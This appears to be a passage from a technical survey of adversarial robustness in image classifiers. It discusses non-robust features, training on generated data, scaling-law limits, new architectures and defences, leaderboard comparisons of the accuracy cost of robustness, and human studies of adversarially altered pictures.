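In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) changed the training images but not the training method. They proposed that some patterns in photographs predict the label well, even though a tiny change to the image can reverse them. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that helps predict the label, so networks learn these patterns along with the ones people use.

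The definitions are for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1.

useful: E( y × f(x) ) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

robustly useful: E( min over δ in Δ of y × f(x + δ) ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is one that is useful on clean images but that an attacker can make useless or misleading.

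In the first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they started from another, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network computed nearly the same features for it as for the training image. The resulting image kept the training image's label, but its other features came from the random image and so carried no information about that label. A new network with standard training on these images classified about 85% of clean test images correctly. Under an ℓ2 attack of 0.25, it scored about 48%, compared with 8.66% for the standard network in the budget table.

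The effect is much weaker against larger changes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment. Standard training on such pictures gave 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, while adversarial training gave 61.6%, so filtering the data is no substitute for adversarial training.

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues did the reverse. They attacked each training image until a standard network gave it a chosen wrong label, then made that its training label. A person would see, for example, a clear photograph of a dog with the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

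| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%. The networks had learned something true about cats from faintly altered pictures of other things.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, offered another explanation, that the attack may also add faint traces of the features that people use. When the new labels are random, even slight traces would help a network. Goh found that they could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy. The fixed rule avoids this problem. If every dog gets the label "cat", a network that relies on visible dog features will call the dogs in the test set cats. The 43.7% accuracy under this rule must come from features strong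 enough to outweigh that error, and Goh found no evidence of leakage in this case.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objected that some adversarial examples are unrelated to patterns in the data. He constructed examples that fooled one network but didn't transfer to others, and a new network trained on them couldn't learn to classify. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist alongside those that exploit patterns in the data. They argued that useful non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable unless training discourages their use. They also found that the network designs that learned most from images altered to fool a ResNet-50 were fooled most often by its adversarial examples, which supports their explanation of transfer.

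If a robust network has to ignore non-robust features, it loses whatever accuracy they add. But the experiments measure how accurate a network can be with non-robust features alone, which may be very different from how much accuracy they add to robust ones. A network that made full use of the robust features might not need the non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial task where this is the case, in which standard training finds a fragile classifier although a perfectly accurate and robust one exists.

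### Extra photographs and generated images

The sample-size theorem suggests that robust networks need more training images. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues used a standard network to label 500,000 additional photographs, then added them to CIFAR-10 for adversarial training. Their network is the 2019 leader in the leaderboard above.

Rice and colleagues tested the same photographs in a more controlled experiment, with one ResNet-18 design and one attack. Using the photographs raised the best robust accuracy during training from 53.3% to 59.8%, and was the only change they tried that clearly improved on early stopping.

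The extra images don't have to be photographs. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used pictures from image generators that had learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a better generator. RobustBench lists three networks of the same overall size, WideResNet-70-16 (70 layers, 16 times the basic width):

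| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| With 100 million generated pictures (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| With 50 million better pictures (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Over three years, clean accuracy rose by 8 points and robust accuracy by 13.5. Other details of training changed as well, so the pictures may not account for all of this. Wu and colleagues isolated their effect by varying only the share of generated pictures in the training of a vision transformer:

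| Share of generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The first row exaggerates the gain because vision transformers over-fit easily on small data sets, and Wu and colleagues kept the final version of each network instead of stopping early. Still, both accuracies continue to rise between 50% and 90%, and a network trained without real photographs did very well.

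Robust and clean accuracy both rose, so the earlier networks were well short of the limit at which raising robust accuracy would have to lower clean accuracy. Much of their lost clean accuracy was therefore avoidable. The generators learned from the same 50,000 photographs, which suggests those photographs contained most of the necessary information. This fits the third explanation better than it fits a simple shortage of photographs.

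However, the results don't show that the trade-off has disappeared. The accuracy lost to robustness is the difference in clean accuracy between a standard and a robust network trained on the same images, and extra images may also make the standard network more accurate. The best standard classifiers now score close to 100% on clean CIFAR-10 images.

### The scaling study of Bartoldson and colleagues

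Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied how far larger networks and more generated pictures could improve robustness. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million pictures from seven generator settings of very different quality. The study covered 233 combinations of network and data set, and almost every picture appeared only once in a training run. They always trained with TRADES, using β = 5 and a ten-step attack at 8/255.

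They measured picture quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. A lower FID is better, and 0 means the statistics match exactly. The FID scores for the seven settings ranged from 35.54 to 1.65.

Their main formula predicts the loss on attacked test images from the number of weights N, the number of pictures D and the FID:

L = A/Nᵃ + B′/Dᵇ + E′

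B′ = B × (1 + FID)^(−0.28)

E′ = E × (1 + FID)^0.16

The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, a = 0.24 and b = 0.23. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the data set grows, and the third is the loss that no amount of scale removes. Poorer pictures raise this last term. The loss combines clean and robust performance, because it is the TRADES loss. A straight line fitted to the results converts it to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

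accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

Bartoldson and colleagues used the study to plan better training runs. According to the formula, the best way to use a given amount of computation is to increase the network and the data set at about the same rate. By this standard, the 2023 network in the table above was too large for its data. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, about a point higher than the 2023 network. Their largest run used 366 million weights and 500 million training pictures, 300 million of them distinct. It reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

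The formula predicts a loss of about 0.70 for that run, which corresponds to 74% accuracy under PGD. AutoAttack accuracy is usually about a percentage point lower, so the prediction was close, even though the network and data set were both larger than those in the main study. This is good evidence that the formula can be extrapolated modestly beyond that study.

The predicted ceiling requires much more. Letting N and D grow without limit leaves only E′:

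| Picture quality | Remaining loss | Predicted accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FID 1.65, the best generator in the study | 0.56 | 84% |
| FID 0, main formula | 0.48 | 90% |
| FID 0, an alternative formula | 0.52 | 87% |

The "ceiling near 90%" therefore assumes a perfect generator. With the best generator in the study, the same formula levels off about six points lower. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate human accuracy on the attacked images at about 90%, based on a small test described in a later section. They estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their record network. That many operations would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024.

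The figure of 10³⁰ is best treated as a rough illustration. The curve is almost flat near its ceiling, so a small change in the target greatly changes the number of operations needed. With the published constants and perfect pictures, 10³⁰ operations give about 88.7%, while 87% takes roughly 3 × 10²⁶, thousands of times fewer. Under the alternative formula, no number of operations is enough to reach 90%. Both formulas fit the measured runs well, so those runs don't show which ceiling is right.

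The conversion from loss to accuracy is also an extrapolation. The straight line can't hold everywhere, because it would give an accuracy of 126% at zero loss, and nobody knows where it starts to bend. No run used generated pictures with an FID below 1.65, and pictures that match real ones on the statistics FID measures may still be less useful.

Above all, the constants apply to one family of networks and one training method. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will need better methods and designs rather than scale alone. A better design would change A, B and perhaps E. The study is therefore strong evidence that scaling up the 2024 networks and training method brings slow, diminishing gains, but much weaker evidence of a limit on CIFAR-10 classifiers in general.

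### Newer network designs

Vision transformers have already improved on that recipe's best result. Wu and colleagues compared theirs with the 2023 WideResNet, using the same set of 50 million generated pictures:

| Network | Passes through the data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Vision transformer, base size | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
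| Vision transformer, base size | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Vision transformer, large | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Vision transformer, large | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

(A "pass" here is a fixed number of training steps, not a pass through all 50 million pictures.)

The base transformer has about a third as many weights as the WideResNet. Besides the design, Wu and colleagues changed the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights. With the WideResNets' usual optimiser, the transformer's clean accuracy was only 75.06%. The new optimiser made almost no difference to a smaller WideResNet, so the optimiser alone doesn't explain the transformer's advantage.

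The large transformer, trained for robustness in 2025, has a clean accuracy of 95.76%. This is higher than the 95.2% that Mądry and colleagues got in 2017 from standard training of the network that served as the original reference. A modern transformer with standard training would be a fairer comparison.

Robust ImageNet classifiers have improved in a similar way. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), Singh, Croce and Hein adversarially trained ConvNeXts, a modern convolutional design. They started from networks with ordinary ImageNet training, used heavy image augmentation, and replaced the first layer, which cuts the picture into coarse patches, with several small convolutions. The table lists results for four model sizes at a perturbation limit of 4/255, alongside the published clean accuracies of ordinary ConvNeXts.

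| Size (millions of weights) | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, robust | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (about 28) | 82.1% | 72.72% | 49.46% |
| Small (about 50) | 83.1% | 74.10% | 52.42% |
| Base (about 89) | 83.8% | 75.90% | 56.14% |
| Large (about 198) | 84.3% | 77.00% | 57.70% |

The loss of clean accuracy falls from 9.4 points in the smallest network to 7.3 in the largest, and robust accuracy rises by 8 points. The first layers differ between the standard and robust versions of each network, so the losses are approximate. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with two networks. On ImageNet, though, even the largest ConvNeXt loses a substantial amount of clean accuracy.

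### Changes after training

Developers can also try to improve an existing robust network without training it again. MixedNUTS combines its answers with those of a standard network. For each label i, the mixture adds the two networks' probabilities:

p(i) = (1 − α) × p_standard(i) + α × p_robust(i)

An attacker can easily make the standard network give a wrong label a probability close to 1. The mixture is still right if the robust network's probability for the correct label exceeds its probability for every other label by more than (1 − α)/α, which is about 0.43 for α = 0.7. Suppose the robust network gives "cat" 0.70 and "dog" 0.20 for an attacked picture of a cat, while the standard network gives "dog" 1. The mixture correctly chooses "cat", with a probability of 0.49 against 0.44 for "dog".

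On a clean picture of a dog, the robust network might give "cat" 0.45 and "dog" 0.40. If the standard network gives "dog" 0.95 and "cat" 0.05, the mixture of the two classifies the picture as "dog". Mixing works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Before mixing, MixedNUTS transforms the robust network's scores to widen this difference in confidence, which requires fitting only a few constants.

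| Data set | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust network alone | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust network alone | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |

On CIFAR-100, the mixture gained almost eight points of clean accuracy and lost less than one point of robust accuracy, which is a very good trade-off. The developers measured robustness with a version of AutoAttack adapted to the mixture, which is stronger evidence than the usual test. But they designed both the attack and the defence, so an attack designed by someone else would still be valuable. The gain in clean accuracy also depends on how good the standard network is, and it doesn't mean that a single network has learned to be both more accurate and robust.

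MeanSparse instead tries to raise robust accuracy while leaving clean accuracy almost unchanged. It adds an operation to a robust network's internal features. If a feature has mean μ and standard deviation σ on the training images, each value v becomes:

μ, if |v − μ| ≤ kσ

v, otherwise

For example, with μ = 2, σ = 0.5 and k = 0.2, every value from 1.9 to 2.1 becomes 2. An attack that moves the feature from 2.00 to 2.08 then has no effect on later layers. The developers choose k small enough to keep nearly all the clean accuracy.

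MeanSparse lowered the clean accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' record-setting network by only 0.08 points, but its gain in robust accuracy disappeared under the BPDA attacks described in the leaderboard section. There is therefore no good evidence that it made this network more robust.

### Training methods of 2026

Recent training methods bring much smaller gains than extra data when the network and the images stay the same. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied boundary images, which they define as training images that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can push into the wrong class. Varying the strength of the training attack on these images affected clean accuracy but hardly changed the network's final robustness. Weakening the attack on the other images greatly reduced robustness.

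RAAT therefore uses a weaker attack on boundary images. It also makes two altered copies of each image (by cropping or flipping it, for example), attacks both and blends the results. It then trains the network so that its prediction for the blend is close to the average of its predictions for the two unattacked copies, weighted in the same proportions as the blend.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces A3, a small module that rescales a network's internal signals. During training, A3 also produces a deliberately worse, amplified version of those signals, and the network learns to keep its normal output away from that version.

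The table shows what each method added on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. ReBAT is an earlier method that averages a network's weights over the course of training.

| Change | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAAT instead of ordinary adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 82.92% → 83.69% | 46.74% → 47.94% |
| RAAT instead of ordinary adversarial training | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% → 87.54% | 50.96% → 51.76% |
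| RAAT added to ReBAT | PreActResNet-18 | 82.09% → 82.76% | 50.72% → 51.65% |
| A3 added to ordinary adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 85.04% → 84.37% | 44.28% → 47.28% |

RAAT improves both clean and robust accuracy, but by about a point or less. The results without ReBAT are averages of three runs that typically varied by 0.2 to 0.4 points, so the smallest gain, 0.05 points of clean accuracy, could easily be due to chance.

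A3's gain is larger, but it depends heavily on the attack. Accuracy rose 9.5 points under 20-step PGD, from 49.12% to 58.66%, but only 3 points under AutoAttack. The module probably weakens PGD as well as making the network more robust. Both studies trained a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training as a baseline, yet these baselines differ by 2.5 points under AutoAttack, and A3's final score is only half a point above the better one. Training details can therefore matter more than the new method, as Rice and colleagues found with early stopping.

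A third line of work aims to preserve what a network learned in earlier training. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) took vision transformers trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet and adapted them to CIFAR-10 with adversarial training. They found 5% of the weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient during this adversarial training. Their method, SAFT, identifies those weights in one pass through the images and updates only them.

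On a base-size transformer, SAFT was more accurate than updating every weight under all four attacks tested. Compared with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, it scored 3.04 points higher on clean images and 2.83 points higher under 20-step PGD. Leaving most weights unchanged may therefore preserve some clean accuracy as well as save memory.

The selected weights, which Wang, Ding and Wang call "robustness-critical", also matter for ordinary classification. Setting them to zero in an adversarially trained transformer cut its accuracy under PGD from 43.60% to 3.70% and its clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%. Removing a random 5% of its weights left clean accuracy at 81.83%.

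## Comparisons across many published models

Training experiments change one factor at a time, but they cover few networks. Other researchers measure dozens of models that different groups have already published, which can show whether a pattern holds beyond one laboratory's networks. However, these models differ in architecture, training data and training recipe all at once, so a correlation between two scores isn't enough to identify its cause.

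### Eighteen networks without robust training

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks from 2012 to 2017, none of which had adversarial training. Their clean accuracy ranged from 41.5% for a tiny MobileNet built for phones to 82.7% for NASNet, which was designed by automated search.

Strong attacks succeed on nearly every image against such networks, so Su and colleagues measured how large a change the attacks needed. They drew 1,000 validation images and left out those that a network misclassified. For each remaining image, they chose a random wrong label and searched for the smallest change that made the network predict it. They used a multi-step gradient attack for the ℓ∞ norm and the Carlini-Wagner attack for ℓ2. On 100 images they also computed CLEVER, a statistical estimate of the distance within which no adversarial example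 exists.

By all three measures, accuracy and robustness pulled in opposite directions. The fitted line for ℓ∞, with pixel values from 0 to 1, was:

average smallest change = 0.029 × ln(1 − accuracy) + 0.062

For AlexNet, with an accuracy of 56.9%, this gives 0.038, or about 10 levels out of 255. For NASNet it gives 0.011, or about 3 levels. Su and colleagues kept more of the 1,000 images for the more accurate networks, so those networks might have been tested on harder images. To check this, they repeated the test on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, and the trend remained.

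Su and colleagues fitted the line to only six networks, so it is still weaker evidence than it looks. These six were on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that no other network in the study was both more accurate and more robust. Points chosen this way always slope downwards, whatever the results for the other networks. One MobileNet was about as accurate as AlexNet, at 59.1%, but was among the easiest networks to fool, while AlexNet was the hardest. Within some families, accuracy and robustness rose together. Going from 50 to 152 layers raised a ResNet's accuracy from 75.6% to 77.8%, and the deeper ResNets were also slightly more robust under ℓ∞. Su and colleagues concluded that architecture affects robustness more than size does.

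The formula also can't hold for today's best models. It reaches zero at an accuracy of 88.2%, and ImageNet models have since reached 91.0%.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues tested 36 vision models with black-box attacks that altered images heavily, for example with geometric masks or image corruptions, with no limit on the size of the changes. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a 13.4-point drop in the attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in training images with a 3.2-point drop. Models trained on more images also tended to be larger, so the second figure partly reflects model size. Larger models can therefore be harder to fool with visible changes, even if a gradient attack still needs only a tiny change to fool them.

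### Robust models compared with each other

Croce and colleagues plotted the clean and robust accuracy of 54 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard. Every highly robust model had noticeably lower clean accuracy than standard models. Among the robust models, though, the two accuracies often rise together. Three networks from one 2021 paper, all trained with generated pictures, are an example:

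| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, robust | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| WideResNet-70-16, robust | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-106-16, robust | 88.50% | 64.58% |
| WideResNet-28-10, standard | 94.78% | 0% |

The same thing happens on ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists two robust vision transformers with the same design and 87.8 million weights each. One has 75.3% clean accuracy and 38.8% robust accuracy, and the other has 79.1% and 53.1%. The second is better on both measures, so the first fell well short of what its design allowed.

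For a given network and data set, there is still a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, which forms a curve with the standard model at one end. A larger network, more images or a better training recipe moves the whole curve upwards. Most models on a leaderboard track were trained against a similar budget, so each one is a point partway along its own curve. Differences between these points mostly reflect how good the networks, data and recipes are. A plot of robust models alone doesn't show how much clean accuracy each one lost relative to the standard model on its own curve.

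Clean and robust accuracy are correlated partly because robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times the share of correctly classified images that the network still gets right under attack. If that share is 70% for two networks, one with 80% clean accuracy has 56% robust accuracy, and one with 90% has 63%.

The correlation also depends on which models we include. The same leaderboard lists a failed defence with 93.79% clean and 0.26% robust accuracy, and another with 92.80% clean and 29.35% robust accuracy. Adding such models weakens or reverses the correlation.

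### Calibration, shifted data and classes

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the pictures for which it reports 80% confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Croce and colleagues found an error of 4% for the standard CIFAR-10 model and an average of 21% for the ℓ∞-robust ones, with a maximum of 70%. Most robust models were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. Rescaling each model's scores by a suitable constant removed much, but not all, of the difference.

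Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, seem to contradict this. They paired 71 robust models with standard versions of the same architectures, and reported an average CIFAR-10 calibration error of 67% for the standard versions and 19% for the robust ones. The 67% is hard to believe, because a network that is right 95% of the time, as most of these standard versions are, would have a calibration error of only 5% even if it were completely certain of every answer. Both studies find that robust models are less confident, which is a benefit when they are wrong but a drawback when they are right.

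Croce and colleagues also measured accuracy on unattacked pictures from CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set, and CINIC-10, which has similar pictures from another source. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 were also more accurate on both of these sets. But they often had higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 too, which alone could explain the result.

Their finding that more robust models treat classes more equally needs similar care. They measured this by dividing the standard deviation of robust accuracy across classes by its average. If the deviation stays at 10 points while the average rises from 40% to 60%, this ratio falls from 25% to 17%, even though the weakest classes are as far behind the average as before.

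### The choice of baseline

The measured cost of robustness depends heavily on which standard model we compare a robust one with. For example, the 2019 CIFAR-10 leader by Carmon and colleagues is a WideResNet-28-10 with a clean accuracy of 89.69%:

| Standard baseline | Its clean accuracy | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|
| Best model on the public list | 99.50% | 9.81 |
| Best model by 2019 | 99.37% | 9.68 |
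| Median of the ten best | 99.28% | 9.59 |
| Median model | 98.90% | 9.21 |
| Same architecture, Bunzel's figure | 96.00% | 6.31 |
| Same architecture, trained by Grabinski and colleagues | 95.10% | 5.41 |
| Same architecture, RobustBench's copy | 94.78% | 5.09 |

The first four baselines suit someone who is choosing a model to use and could pick any standard one instead. They also benefit from better architectures and more data, so comparing against them overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training alone. Measuring that loss requires a standard model with the same architecture, the same training images and an equally well-tuned recipe. Even the last three rows don't fully meet this requirement, because Carmon and colleagues also trained on 500,000 extra photographs.

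Bunzel made this kind of comparison for all 186 robust models in VanillaBench. The first four baselines come from Papers with Code, a site that collects published scores. The architecture baselines come from software libraries and the original papers, and cover 184 of the models. The table shows how many points, on average, robust models fall below each baseline.

| Track | Models | Best | Best by the same year | Median of ten best | Median | Same or similar architecture |
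|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 12.0 | 11.9 | 11.8 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 29.5 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 24.3 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 17.9 | 17.8 | 16.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

Every average shows a loss in ordinary accuracy. A few individual models score higher than the baseline for their architecture, by at most 0.4 points. On ImageNet, comparing against the best standard model instead of the median one nearly doubles the apparent loss.

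### Checking the VanillaBench figures

Of the 184 architecture matches, 94 use a substitute because Bunzel found no published standard score for the exact design. The substitute for WideResNet-70-16, a common choice for robust training, is the smaller WideResNet-40-8. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, report a 4.66% error for that network on CIFAR-10, or 95.34% accuracy, but give no CIFAR-100 figure for it.

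Bunzel nevertheless lists the top CIFAR-100 model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, as 20.21 points below its substitute. The two numbers add up to 95.34%, so the baseline is a CIFAR-10 score. The best CIFAR-100 accuracy among the networks that Zagoruyko and Komodakis compared by depth and width is 79.57%, and Bunzel's own figure for WideResNet-28-10 is 80.75%. Compared with either figure, the top model loses about 4 to 6 points instead of 20. The same mistake produces the largest loss on the track, 34.48 points, for a model with 60.86% clean accuracy.

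The 17.5-point average for CIFAR-100 is therefore too high. Counting only exact architecture matches lowers it to 14.0 points, but that average covers just ten models and isn't a corrected figure for all 38. The same restriction changes the averages on the other tracks little. The average is 7.9 points for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ and 4.0 under ℓ2, and it stays at 8.5 on ImageNet.

The measured loss in clean accuracy depends on how the standard model was trained, even when the architecture is the same. A standard ResNet-50 scores 76.52% on ImageNet in Croce and colleagues' tables and 80.37% in Grabinski and colleagues' tables, which use a version from another software library. A robust ResNet-50 with 64.02% clean accuracy therefore loses either 12.5 or 16.4 points, depending on the baseline. Bunzel deliberately used torchvision's older training recipes for ImageNet networks, which makes the loss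 look smaller than it would against a well-tuned standard model.

Robust training can appear to improve ordinary accuracy when the standard network used for comparison was poorly trained. Grabinski and colleagues trained a standard WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 that reached only 87.91%, while a robust network of the same design scored 92.23%, partly because it also trained on extra photographs. In the 30 CIFAR-10 pairs where the standard network reached at least 94%, the robust network always scored lower, by 4.4 to 14.7 points and by about 9 on average. This is close to Bunzel's figure of almost 8 points for exact matches, although the two sets contain different models.

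Bunzel tried to exclude models trained on extra data, but the best ImageNet model stayed in. The highest score is 91.0% with or without the exclusion, and it belongs to *CoCa* (2022), which learned from two huge collections, JFT-3B and ALIGN, before its final training on ImageNet. The gap between CoCa and a robust model trained only on ImageNet therefore reflects both the accuracy lost to robustness and the benefit of far more data. Bunzel relied on the website's labels for extra data and warns that they may be imperfect.

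The year-matched baselines are also incomplete. Bunzel gives 93.57% as the best CIFAR-10 accuracy by 2018, but Zagoruyko and Komodakis had already reported 95.83% in 2016. This affects only the robust model by Mądry and colleagues, whose accuracy loss should be at least 8.7 points instead of 6.4.

Some figure captions in the study also contradict its tables. One caption gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞, but the average in the tables is 87.49%. The numbers here come from the tables, which match RobustBench on the scores of individual models.

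All these averages mix old and new models. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024, and the gap to the best standard model of the same year fell from 25 points to under 14. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ average 93.65% on clean images, which is 5.9 points below the best standard model but only about 2 points below the standard WideResNets that Bunzel uses (95.34% and 96.00%). However, many of the newer robust models trained on millions of generated images and those WideResNets did not, so adversarial training probably still lowers clean accuracy by more than 2 points.

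## Tests with people and evidence from deployed systems

All the robust accuracies above assume that no permitted change alters what a picture shows, and only people can check this. A model is scored as wrong whenever its label differs from the original, even if the attack has turned a horse into something else and the new label is correct.

### Changes made by attacking standard networks

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed altered photographs to 38 people. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random black-and-white patterns, and the participant pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The researchers had altered the pictures to fool ten ImageNet networks at once, with a large ℓ∞ limit of 32 levels out of 255. As a control, they added the same change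 flipped upside down, which is just as noisy but almost never fools a network.

| Choice | Participants | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than on the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Adversarial changes to images have a real but small effect on people. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that people's error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control. The ten networks misclassified every altered picture.

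Noise that only makes a picture harder to recognize would also cause errors, so Elsayed and colleagues added a test in which neither answer was correct. For example, they might show an airplane altered towards "dog" and ask whether it was a cat or a dog. People chose the attacker's label more than half the time, so the change was biasing them towards that label. With unlimited time, people generally weren't fooled.

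Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and cut the budget to between 2 and 16 levels. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, participants saw two altered copies of one photograph and chose the copy that looked more like a named class, such as a cat, even if the photograph showed an omelet. In one of these experiments, at a budget of 2 levels, people chose the copy altered toward the named class on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that the attack hadn't targeted chose that copy on 85.3% of trials. The bias in people was faint, and they still made few mistakes when labeling a single picture at 16 levels.

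Researchers disagree about how similarly people and networks interpret adversarial images. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people can often anticipate the label a machine will give to such an image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reports that this agreement fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and possible answers. The dispute matters little for robust accuracy because, on either view, a person with time to look would still give the correct label to an image altered to fool a standard network.

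### Changes made by attacking robust networks

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested how people respond to pictures made by attacking robust networks. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds, and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. They altered the pictures by running PGD on versions of a ResNet-50, with an ℓ2 budget of up to 30.

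Changes computed from a standard ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people. Changes computed from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, at a budget of 30, led people to give answers that didn't match the original picture about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste doesn't explain the result.

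A robust network is unaffected by most faint patterns, so an attacker has to add something to the image that looks like the other class. People then see the other class too, although they typically needed a change about twice as large as a second robust network did.

An ℓ2 budget of 30 is about five times what the benchmark allows, since changing every value of a 224-by-224 picture by the usual 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 6.1. It is still small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs, and random noise with an ℓ2 length of 30 doesn't confuse people. The experiment shows that labels can change under quite small attacks, but not that they change under attacks as small as those on the ImageNet leaderboard.

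### The highest score worth aiming for

Bartoldson and colleagues checked the CIFAR-10 benchmark. Their record network, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the research team labelled those attacked images, rated their confidence in each label as "low" or "high", and then labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a model that accepts pictures and text, labelled the attacked images as a fourth rater.

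An attacked picture counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave it the original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, 7.3% of the whole test set. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most raters made the same mistake as the network, for instance because a horse now looked like another animal. Most of the rest showed nothing recognisable.

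The study's better-known estimate is that people would score about 90% on the attacked test set. This assumes they would get all of the 7,371 easier pictures right, and it implies an average of about 64% on the 2,629 difficult ones. The raters scored about 25 percentage points higher on the unaltered versions of the difficult pictures, but still missed more than a tenth of them. About a third of their errors on the attacked versions may therefore come from pictures that are hard to make out at 32 by 32 pixels even without an attack.

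A perfect score at 8/255 is therefore the wrong target. A classifier that agreed with people on every picture would fail on the 727 invalid ones, so it could reach at most 92.7%. This limit is rough because it depends on three raters who all worked on the project. It could also be too high, since the attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might have produced invalid versions of some of the other 7,371 pictures.

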